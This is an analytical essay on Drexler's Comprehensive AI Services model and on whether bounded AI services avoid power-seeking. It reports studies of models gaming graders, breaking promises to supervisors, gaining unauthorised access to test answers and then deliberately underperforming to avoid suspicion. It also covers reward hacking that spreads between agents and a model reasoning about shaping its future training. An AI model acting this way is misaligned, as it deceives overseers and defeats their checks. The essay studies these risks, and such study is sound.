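# Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to a superintelligent agent

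## What Drexler proposed and what he argued against

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is a model of how very capable artificial intelligence could be organised. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job, can come to exceed human ability in every field without anyone building a single machine with aims of its own.

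### The agent in the older picture

The view Drexler argued against goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known treatment in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Much of the discussion around that book imagined a single system that repeatedly rewrites itself, becoming more capable each time, while pursuing goals about the world. Drexler calls this system an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent.

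Writers on the subject usually treat such an agent as a utility maximiser, meaning that its choices can be described as maximising the expected value of a single function over outcomes. The system picks the action a with the largest sum of p(o|a) × u(o) over all outcomes, where u(o) is the number the function assigns to outcome o and p(o|a) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes action a. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that any agent behaves as if it had such a function if its preferences meet a few consistency conditions, such as being able to rank any two options and never ranking options in a circle. Drexler points out that even a system that never does anything meets these conditions, as does one that acts only once. The theorem also doesn't restrict what the function is about, which could be the quality of one French sentence or the state of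 the world for all time to come. In the older picture, the AGI agent's function is about the world's future.

Bostrom added two claims that make this agent alarming. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not have good goals. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain subgoals help achieve many different final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names self-preservation, preserving current goals, becoming more intelligent, better technology and more resources. Drexler recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, made this point with the example of a machine told to play the best possible game of chess, which might try to convert everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. If both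 claims are true, a superintelligent agent looks dangerous almost regardless of what its designers ask it to do. Drexler accepts both claims but denies that the second applies to goals that are narrow and short-term.

Drexler also offers an explanation for why the agent came to seem inevitable. The rational agent began as an idealised human decision maker. He argues that theorists removed the human values and limits but kept the role that a mind plays for a person, so intelligence continued to fill a "mind-shaped slot". Unlike animals, which have to exist continuously, look after themselves and learn from what happens to them, software can start on demand and acquire a skill by download. The rational-agent model's human origins don't refute it, since it might still fit machines. Drexler acknowledges that others have argued persuasively that design or accident could push AI systems toward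 mind-like agency. He disputes only how much of the range of possible systems this affects.

### From shared documents to a 210-page report

Drexler wrote the material as a series of Google Docs, largely in response to arguments among AI safety researchers at the time, and shared them between December 2016 and November 2018. He made the case publicly in a 2018 London conference talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, and the institute published the collected documents as a technical report in January 2019. Because the report began as a series of documents, its forty sections overlap, and Drexler apologises in the preface for making only a modest effort to harmonise their terms.

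Many readers learned about the model from a summary that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah posted on the forum LessWrong in the same month, titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A moderator there soon recommended it as the best summary and commentary available. Shah later said that he had needed to read Drexler's 210 pages three or four times to understand them, and that he did not mean this as a compliment.

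### Services that make services

In Shah's summary of the central definition, a service is an AI system that produces bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The task ends with a finished product, such as a translated page or a proof, and uses limited computing power and data. Drexler puts more emphasis on the client. He describes a service as a task that a system performs for a person or another program, as when the vision component of a self-driving car serves the component that steers. He borrows this approach from software engineering, where designers begin with the behaviour they want and then ask what could produce it.

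The definition of a service is looser than it seems. In the discussion under his post, Shah counted a program that writes long-range plans as a service, because each plan is a finite product delivered in finite time. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, doubted that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" a safe goal to give to software at all, and read him as wanting people to break it into narrower tasks first. The disagreement matters a great deal because a plan can have effects far beyond the computation that produced it.

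Drexler's explanation of how a world of services would reach superintelligence starts with AI research. This research consists of tasks such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs, designing chips, testing, and consulting the people who will use the result. If AI can eventually automate or speed up anything people do, it will eventually speed up all of AI research, including the parts people still do by hand. This was already under way when he wrote. By 2017 researchers had programs that searched for better network architectures, training settings, and even rules by which a network adjusts its own weights, although people still had to define the search space.

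When an automated search finds a better training method, developers build it into their tools, and the improved tools make the next search faster. No program in this loop has to modify itself. Other programs (and people, for as long as they are useful) build and test a better network-designing program to replace the old one. Drexler compares this process to the existing AI research community, where loosely connected groups improve the whole field's methods and no "self" does the improving.

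That argument from tasks is not enough to support the model, since one enormous agent could in principle do all the automated research. Drexler thinks separate services are favoured because the tasks are only loosely coupled and none of them requires competence at everything. He expects basic research to run with little human involvement, because its outputs are building blocks that need not affect the world directly, and he regards this as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. People are involved when the research is applied, since that work already includes finding out what users want.

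Any set of narrow tools would have gaps, so the model includes the service of developing new services. When someone requests a task that no existing service performs, development services interpret the request, ask the client questions, propose designs, then combine existing components or train a new system, test it, and monitor it in use. The collection can therefore extend itself to any task, even though no member of it can do everything. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, Drexler summarized this as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". By his account, anyone who says that an AGI agent could provide something CAIS could not has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as unworkable. This argument establishes the generality of CAIS only by definition. It leaves open whether a collection of services would do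 the work as well as a single agent, which Drexler maintains and Shah doubts.

The same slides set the two pictures side by side, in terms close to these:

| | AGI-agent model | AI-services model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical form | Distinct agents | Networked services |
| Standard for judging an action | One global utility function | The objective of the task |
| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Finishing the task |
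| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | More focus and effectiveness |
| Source of recursive improvement | An agent that improves itself | Automated AI research and development |
| Course of a rapid takeoff | Autonomous and abrupt | Managed, though possibly swift |

### Translation, and the difference between learning and competence

Drexler's favourite example of a service is machine translation. The task is narrow, because the system takes in text, outputs a translation and then stops, but doing it superbly takes almost unlimited knowledge. A translator of chemistry textbooks has to know chemistry, and a translator of novels needs history, psychology and a feel for what people leave unsaid. Drexler uses the example to argue that a system can learn more and more about the world without its goal becoming any broader than translating the text it is given.

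Drexler used existing systems to show that the separation was real. Google had trained its neural translator on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A multilingual version handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters than the single-pair model, and sentences that meant the same thing in different languages had similar internal representations, so it had learned something like meaning. The training data, the objective and the limits on computing resources together set the scope of the task, without a formal specification of translation or a rule forbidding the system to do anything else. Drexler thinks a wide range of other tasks can follow this pattern, but he calls it an open question how wide.

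His other distinction is between the capacity to learn and the ability to perform, which he thinks the word "intelligence" conflates. We call a child intelligent for how quickly she learns, and an expert for what he can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, he could still solve problems brilliantly and we would still call him intelligent. The two abilities are hard to separate in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system, freezing it and releasing it. The released version can stay fixed however well it performs. Reinforcement learning also allows this separation, because numerical rewards for success shape a system's behaviour during training and the finished system acts without receiving any.

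Separating training from use also makes commercial sense. If a thousand self-driving cars send their experience to a central laboratory, it gathers driving data a thousand times faster than one car could, and each car bears a thousandth of the training cost. The laboratory can also test each upgrade before any car receives it. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. Drexler's interest is in control, since a system that does not change while it works is easier to test and predict.

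Shah thought this missed the systems that people worry about. Some systems keep learning after release, and even one with frozen weights may have an external memory and its own planning process, so its behaviour changes with what it has stored. Freezing the weights would not make such a system predictable in the way Drexler wants. The objection seems right, but it only refutes the claim that competence is always static, not the claim that it can be. Drexler makes the weaker claim in a much later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he says that developers can keep training and use separate wherever that is useful.

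### A forecast, a recommendation and a list of dangers

Drexler's CAIS model combines a description of AI development with advice to developers. He argues that AI is already developing as a growing set of task-focused services, and that this pattern can continue all the way to superintelligence. He also argues that developers should deliberately keep to the pattern because it is safer and requires little sacrifice. In his slides, Drexler calls the framework "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and Shah also read it mainly as a different prediction of how superintelligence will arrive. If companies went on to build broad autonomous agents, that would be evidence against the description, but the advice might become more urgent. Drexler considers it fortunate that the description and the advice agree, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what they are already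 doing.

His later work fits neither label well. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), a long-time reader, places it a stage before both in his sympathetic guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He says Drexler wants readers to see what could be built so that they choose better among the options. That is a fair reading of the recent essays, but it fits the 2019 report less well, because the report makes forecasts, including that high-level services will, or readily could, come before superintelligent agents.

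Drexler treats agents as one class of product that services can deliver. Many would be useful and stable, such as the software that drives a car, but he concedes that dangerous agents would also become easier to build. A collection of services able to make anything can make a self-modifying AGI agent, and because so many people want to see one, he expects somebody to build it unless others actively prevent it. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. However, he disputes that agents are a necessary step toward comprehensive services, or that they would add much value once those services exist.

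Drexler does not promise that a world of services would be safe. A section of the report sets out its dangers, beginning with the construction of dangerous agents. Services could also help malicious people do harm in ways that nobody has yet imagined. Even without malice, they could disrupt employment, privacy, business and military security, where a service to one person can threaten another. Some services would harm people who enjoy using them. Drexler mentions games tuned to be addictive, and elsewhere the chatbot XiaoIce, whose developers trained it to keep conversations going for as long as possible. He fears that this problem may prove intractable because the victims welcome the product. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting under Shah's post, still thought that Drexler paid too little attention to human weakness. Dai argued that Drexler framed the matter as what people might choose to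 do with AI, and so overlooked the ways in which AI by default makes human judgement worse.

The remaining danger on Drexler's list is that closely interacting services might unintentionally begin to behave like an agent, which bears directly on the model's own claims. He asks for more research on when this would happen and says that it will require agent-centred safety work. People might also deliberately build a system to pursue an open-ended goal. He imagines a learning system with full access to the internet, including other AI services, whose only objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system could bet against a company's shares and then bring down a power grid.

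## Whether bounded tasks remove the motive to seek power

A system whose only objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts can always use more computing power and more access. Drexler holds that a system with a bounded task usually has no use for more of either, however intelligent it is. He bases this on Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which he says "undercuts the generality of instrumental convergence".

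### From orthogonality to small goals

People usually cite the orthogonality thesis to warn that a superintelligent system may not have good goals. The thesis also offers some reassurance, because if intelligence doesn't determine a system's goal, a superintelligent system can have a small one, such as translating the document it has just received.

Bostrom claimed that convergent instrumental goals, such as gathering resources and self-preservation, follow from a wide range of final goals, which leaves room for exceptions. Gathering resources is a kind of investment that takes effort now and helps later. It nearly always makes sense for a goal of indefinite scope and duration, because there is always time left to benefit, but seldom for a job due this afternoon. Self-preservation works the same way, since a translation system's continued existence does nothing for its task once it has delivered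 the page.

A world of services is possible only if practical work consists of bounded tasks or can be divided into them. Drexler maintains that systems with bounded goals can provide comprehensive services, and much human work comes as jobs with a specification, a budget and a delivery date. Shah gave a technical reason to agree. The training methods of 2019 all produced systems that optimise over a limited period, such as one game, and he found it unclear how anyone would use those methods to build a long-term planner.

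Running a company is a harder case. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, thought chief executives were about as close to maximisers as people get, because they have a clear measure of success, very broad powers, and problems that range from worldwide trends to a hurricane at a factory. Shah expected people to keep such jobs for a long time and take advice from AI. Ngo replied that if the adviser does almost all the thinking, it is really the chief executive and the human is only the board. They agreed that the main question is how far such work can be divided into bounded tasks.

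Drexler expects resource-gathering to persist in a world of services. He writes that convergent goals "naturally arise as tropisms and as intended services". In biology, a tropism is growth in some direction without any plan, as when a plant bends toward the light. A popular service might grow like this because its customers' money pays for more computers, even though nothing inside it is trying to grow. Other customers will order a service that acquires resources. Drexler's claim is therefore about motive, and power could still accumulate in a world of services where no system had sought it.

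### Optimisation as a constraint

Drexler argues that "strong optimization is a strong constraint", which is nearly the reverse of the common fear that optimising a system harder makes it more capable and dangerous in general. Shah relays the comparison that engineers optimise a race car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and pushing harder on either doesn't produce a generally capable vehicle. Suppose developers score a system on its task and subtract points for the computing power it uses and the side effects it causes. Any activity that loses more points than it gains then lowers the score, and training tends to remove it. In Shah's account, a process that puts effort into looking for strange plans, such as breaking out of its confinement, will typically find none and will give way to thinking that helps with the task.

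Drexler adds that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, so a service that develops other services would not need a large goal either.

The analogy with vehicles is weaker than it looks. A race car cannot carry forty passengers because the added seats and weight would slow it down, but broad knowledge often improves a language system's work with little drawback, as Drexler's own translation example shows. The charges could remove effort spent away from the task, but they would leave the knowledge that would make such effort effective.

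Training also doesn't remove every trait that fails to help. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that had no effect on reward still became more common over repeated training updates when it tended to occur in high-quality actions. It became rarer when it was paired with low quality, and it could not spread if no action displayed it at the start. These changes followed the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, with reward here in place of reproductive success. This is a toy simulation, but it shows a gap in the argument, because a useless trait can survive optimisation if it tends to occur with useful ones. A penalty would remove such a trait only if it lowered reward enough to outweigh that association.

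### When a detour pays

Minsky's chess machine is a good test of the claim that bounded goals give no reason to gather resources. Its goal, to play the best possible game, concerns only chess but sets no limit on time or hardware. More hardware can always improve the analysis, so converting the surroundings into chess machinery serves the goal. If the machine must instead move within three minutes on the computer it already has, the conversion is useless. A narrow subject alone therefore doesn't remove the motive to gather resources, and Drexler's premise holds here only because his definition of a service also limits time and resources.

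Ngo raised with Shah the case of a service that discovers it could do better at its bounded task by seizing many more resources. Declining would be irrational by the standard of that task, but going ahead seems unsafe, and the service would no longer fit a definition that mentions bounded resources. Shah accepted that the service would go ahead, but hoped there was no way to seize a large amount of resources and put them to productive use before the time ran out.

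Whether a deadline removes the motive to acquire resources depends partly on its length and on any penalty for acquiring them. Suppose a system makes 1 unit of output a day, but could instead spend 3 days acquiring resources, making nothing, and then produce 2 units a day. With a deadline of T days, starting work immediately yields T units and acquiring resources first yields 2(T − 3). Acquiring resources first yields more only if 2(T − 3) > T, which means T > 6. If the developers deduct 5 units for the extra resources, the condition becomes 2(T − 3) − 5 > T, so the deadline has to exceed 11 days.

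More generally, if acquisition takes s days, multiplies the daily output by m and costs c units, it pays when T > (ms + c)/(m − 1). The same invented system looks quite different with other values:

| Days spent acquiring | Daily output afterwards | Detour pays beyond, with no charge | Detour pays beyond, with a charge of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 units | 6 days | 11 days |
| 3 | 10 units | 3.3 days | 3.9 days |
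| Half a day | 2 units | 1 day | 6 days |
| Half a day | 10 units | 0.6 days | 1.1 days |

A more capable system would presumably acquire resources faster and use them better. A deadline short enough to remove the motive to seek power from one system may therefore be too long for its successor, and a penalty of 5 units for acquiring resources would do little to deter a system that gains 10 units a day from them. Bounds can work, but developers would have to tighten them, or raise the penalties, as systems improve. They would also have to notice the acquisition to penalize it.

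Shah specified that he meant a bound on time, not a cap on the value a system can obtain. Suppose success is worth 1, the maximum, and failure is worth 0. A maximiser still prefers a 99.9% chance of success to a 99% chance, because the difference is worth 0.009. It will take extra precautions, such as securing a spare power supply or locking out people who might interfere, unless the penalty for the effort exceeds 0.009. A capped goal can therefore justify open-ended precautions when effort carries little penalty, so restraint has to come from a deadline or a large enough penalty for effort.

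The tasks that people give to AI are also growing longer. The evaluation group METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported in November that public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be roughly a tenfold increase in a year. The figure doesn't measure how far ahead a model plans, and a model may finish 27 hours of human work in much less time. But the formula depends on the length of the task relative to the length of the detour. A longer task leaves room for more steps, and more of them can be preparation that becomes useful before the task ends. All of these tasks are still bounded, so the trend doesn't refute Drexler, but it moves services toward tasks where his argument gives less protection.

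### Goals that nobody specified

The discussion so far has assumed that the system pursues the goal its developers gave it. Training does not guarantee this, because it selects for behaviour that scores well, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

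Shah's worry about systems that learn or plan while running also applies here, because such a system could carry plans from one job to the next, past the bound on any training episode. Shah also raised the possibility of inner optimisers, which are planning processes that training produces inside a system and that search for ways to achieve objectives of their own. The developers' task specification would bound the objective they trained on, but the inner optimiser's objective might be longer-lived or broader. Drexler's argument about bounded goals would then be valid but would not apply to the system they had built.

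Donald Hobson, commenting on Shah's summary, raised the different problem that a capable system may find loopholes its designers did not foresee, even if its goal is exactly the one they specified. Shah replied that plans of this kind need practice, and that a system that has never had the chance to try breaking out of anything is unlikely to succeed the first time. This fairly described the game-playing systems of 2019, which learned by enormous repetition. It is less reassuring for systems that train on thousands of coding tasks with imperfect automatic tests, since that training includes practice at finding loopholes.

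Later models have become quite good at gaining access that nobody granted them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) describes saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model that looked for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of runs on some tests. The paper also collects cases from other laboratories' reports. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might arouse suspicion. Each of these tasks had an end and a finished product, and the models gained the access because it helped before the deadline. Shah's summary said that bounded services lack convergent subgoals, but it made an exception in brackets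 for subgoals that help before the deadline.

### Reward-seeking in the training of o3

A model trained by reinforcement learning might come to pursue the reward itself. Drexler denies that reinforcement learning systems are equivalent to reward-seeking agents. He again separates the training machinery from the model it produces, and argues that the machinery uses rewards only as measurements. When many vehicles pool their experience, it is hard even to say whose reward a given number is. Shah took a similar view of the models of that time, which he thought carried out learned behaviours and could not easily adapt them to changed circumstances. Drexler did not rule out that reinforcement learning could produce a reward-seeker, and he warned that the systems it drives "remain potentially dangerous".

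Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, set out to measure whether a trained model seeks reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader, the process that scores its work, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this, because a model that cares about the task and one that cares about the score behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developers want.

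The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and its users or leadership prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. A prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve the claims in it or recognise the test. The researchers gave the two parties opposite preferences because, in preliminary trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the party they were trying to please shared it.

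The measure is a difference between two rates. For a feature f, such as a compact way of building lists in Python, it is

gap = (rate of f when the grader likes f and the other party doesn't) − (rate of f when the other party likes f and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the gaps pointed to the right party each time. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. Its gap for the list-building feature was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

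They then applied the method to versions of o3 saved at several stages of a single capability-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided increasingly with the grader as training went on, while its preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. In a further experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without it. The invented documents always gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which refusing to falsify regulatory reports left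 the model worse off, showed the same pattern.

These are large effects in a capable model, and changing a model's beliefs is a cleaner test than reading what it writes about its own reasoning. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of situation they tested, and these versions of o3 were not released to the public. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 was trained differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking, and to that extent it favours Drexler.

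Theoretical work gives one reason why training runs might differ. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations, offers a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If developers divide a fixed amount of training among a hundred environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about a hundredth of the practice, while a strategy of working out what the grader favours can earn reward in all of them. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could prevail even from a very low starting probability if training was diverse enough.

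If the prediction is right, building narrow services, as Drexler advises, would be a sound precaution, because a translator trained only on translation has little opportunity to learn a general strategy for pleasing graders. Contrary to his forecast, though, the leading models come from broad training. A company that sells such a model as a coding service limits the task but not the training that shaped the model's aims. Broad training can also help. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits in realistic conversations improved behaviour well outside the training examples, and that the improvement held up under adversarial pressure.

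The o3 results therefore do not contradict Drexler's literal claim, because the training machinery did not seek reward, although the resulting model gradually came to. They weaken the idea that more optimisation on tasks makes a system more devoted to those tasks, because in this run it made the model more attentive to the grader. They also suggest that Shah's description of inflexible learned behaviour no longer fits. When the researchers swapped the late version's beliefs about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted, its behaviour shifted toward what it believed the grader wanted.

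A reward-seeker need not want long-term power. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, which is a bounded goal even though nobody chose it. Drexler's reasoning about deadlines applies to such a system as much as to a translator. It has little use for resources that arrive next month, but tampering with the grader may take only minutes and raise its reward immediately. The experiments do not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, and only the second has an obvious reason to care what happens after the episode ends.

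There are early signs of models considering consequences beyond the current episode. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its present actions might change future versions of itself through training. They had not tried to elicit this, and the tasks mentioned neither training nor future models. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. Even so, Drexler's argument from bounded tasks depends on a system having no reason to consider consequences beyond the episode.

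## Whether services combine into an agent or lose out to one

Even if every service keeps to a small goal and a deadline, the collection might still behave like one agent, with aims that none of its members has. Or it might remain a loose collection and lose out to unified agents, which people choose to build because they do the work better. Drexler argues against both possibilities, for different reasons.

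### Adding up the goals of many services

In informal discussions of AI safety, people often assumed that a group of rational AI agents amounts to one big agent. Drexler finds the case for this very weak, partly because there is no standard way to combine the members' utility functions into one.

Utilities have no natural unit, which makes it difficult to add those of different services. Suppose two services advise on when to release a new engine design. The one built for speed scores releasing today at 10 and releasing next week at 0, while the one built for testing scores the same options at 0 and 1. The totals are 10 for today and 1 for next week, which seems to favor releasing today. But multiplying the testing service's scores by 100 changes none of its choices, and the totals are then 10 for today and 100 for next week. Nothing about the two services makes one set of totals more correct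 than the other.

A group of rational agents can also produce a result that no sensible single agent would choose. Suppose two services share a computer, and each can hold back or grab extra memory. If both hold back, each scores 3. If only one grabs, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both grab, each scores 2. Grabbing is better for each service whatever the other does, so both grab and end up worse off than if both had held back.

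Drexler regards this lack of harmony as useful. Services can compete for a task, or one can propose a plan while another looks for faults in it. In his view, an even more fundamental objection to modeling the group as a single entity is that a client can consult one service without going through the others, which such a model rules out.

These arguments show that a collection of services need not be a utility maximiser, but a particular collection could still be one, or be close enough to one to be dangerous. A company that pays for both engine services from one budget and judges both by profit gives their scores a common unit. It will keep the services that raise profit and drop the rest, and competition among the services may only make the company better at pursuing profit. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also uses companies as its example of how AI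 agents could form a "group agent", which may have different motives from its members.

Whether a user can consult individual services separately depends on how they are packaged. Drexler expects fully developed CAIS to include a service that coordinates the others and provides a seamless interface to them, behaving much as people had imagined an aligned AGI agent would. Someone using that service might never deal with the others directly.

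Drexler worries about unintended agents partly because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler cognitive systems. He expects harmful interactions among services to be routine, so researchers would have plenty of experience with them before facing anything very powerful. That experience would help if the early failures resembled the later ones.

### The service in charge of the others

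A collection of services that can do any task needs some way to decide which ones to use and in what order. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, thought that filling this role might reintroduce the agent Drexler had removed. An overseer trained to combine other services for arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. It would probably also need very long training episodes, because it would have to carry out and monitor complicated plans. A time limit would then offer little protection, and an overseer with goals of its own could use all the other services to pursue them.

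Ngo guessed that Drexler would say the overseer itself consists of bounded services. Shah said he would argue the same, and that people could monitor which services the overseer called and limit the information each one received. Ngo sees the remaining disagreement as whether an overseer divided in this way can compete with an undivided one.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a small example of such coordination. To produce a financial report, one agent asks a second to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to run code that analyses the trends, and then writes up the results. None of the agents could do this alone. The researchers call a network that reaches general ability in this way a "patchwork AGI" and cite Drexler's model as a precedent.

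Drexler sees a network of services as an alternative to a dangerous agent, but Tomašev and colleagues argue that such a network could also be dangerous. Existing agents might suddenly become much more capable as a group when someone introduces a better coordinator, and people might not notice at first. The network might hire human experts for narrow jobs while setting the objectives itself, which would make it the client and the humans the service providers. They propose monitoring for tasks that a group of agents can do but no single member can, and confining agent markets to controlled environments. Their argument is a hypothesis, and the paper includes no experiment showing that such a network would acquire goals.

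Wei Dai proposed a much simpler route from services to an agent. Someone connects a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, then connects that to the internet, where it can call on whatever else it needs. Dai asked why the planner's bounded task would stop it from producing a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving people, or even killing everyone. Shah admitted that his earlier answer had been wrong, because seeking power could be a step in the plan even if the planner itself had no use for power. He felt that this was an easier problem, partly because people could ask for a plan that followed the meaning of their request and not just its wording, but he could not fully explain why.

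Shah also doubted that Drexler would call Dai's construction an AGI agent. Nobody has trained the combined system toward one goal, and its goal changes with each request to the planner. People can read a plan before it is carried out, or check it against a model of what humans approve of. An opaque agent provides no such plan and may resist attempts to change its goal.

These advantages are real, but they only help if someone uses them. Dai had in mind a builder in a hurry who had already removed the part that makes plans suitable for human readers. *Tools want to become agents* raises the further concern that, because the planner is itself one of the resources available to the person requesting a plan, the most effective plan may be to have the planner act. Drexler's point about combining utilities doesn't address this concern, since a single plan gives all the services it uses a common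 objective.

### What agents pick up from one another

Drexler's hopes for competition and criticism depend on services being reasonably independent. He argues that developers can prevent services from adapting to one another's purposes, for example by using fixed functions, which cannot negotiate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents with fixed weights influence one another when they can see each other's work. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, drawn from six commercial models.

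Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's last submission and labelled it accepted if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

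Review by another AI gave only partial protection. A reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates helped more, especially if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the record marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Nothing in these networks was labelled "accepted", but 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings.

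Cheating could spread without a collective goal. The agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission, or copied the only method that worked. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw.

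One result favours Drexler, who lists restarting systems from a saved state as a way to control what they retain. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the gap fell from 38 percentage points to 7.

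But the experiments are evidence against assuming that agents are independent just because nobody has told them to cooperate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that using copies of one model could reduce misalignment within a group. Copies may also share weaknesses, which would make them poor critics of one another.

### Whether anyone needs a unified agent

People were arguing about whether AI had to be an agent well before Drexler's report. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested building "tool AI" that would work like Google Maps, which calculates a route but leaves the driving to the user. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long warned about superintelligent agents, replied that such a tool would have its own dangers and that judging its safety was already part of the specialist's job. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen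 argued that tools would lose out to agents anyway, because systems that act for themselves and learn from the results would be more intelligent and more economically valuable.

Drexler replies that people value AI for what it does for them. Someone who wants a spacecraft designed or a patient cared for needs that particular service, and no single service requires every possible skill. He expects somebody to build an AGI agent anyway, but he thinks economic and military competition do not in themselves require one.

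He also thinks an AGI agent would be harder to build. A single self-modifying system would have to contain the equivalent of an entire automated research industry and every skill it might need. Its one goal would have to motivate all the useful tasks and no others. Drexler argues that talk of "self-improvement" makes this look simple by hiding the work involved.

People could still have a reason to hand over control if AI made better decisions than they did. Drexler expects them to do so in missile defence and high-frequency trading, where a human would be too slow. He sees little need for this in strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader short of time could glance at the options and choose by instinct. Even a strategy that calls for an instant response can take years to prepare, as American nuclear planning shows. Drexler therefore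 expects senior decision makers to keep their authority, because the risks of giving it up would grow and the benefits would shrink.

This argument is persuasive about what leaders would like to do, but weaker about what happens when competitors stop checking. Ngo expected companies to remove people who could no longer improve on the AI's advice, and to merge their narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than the other threats under discussion.

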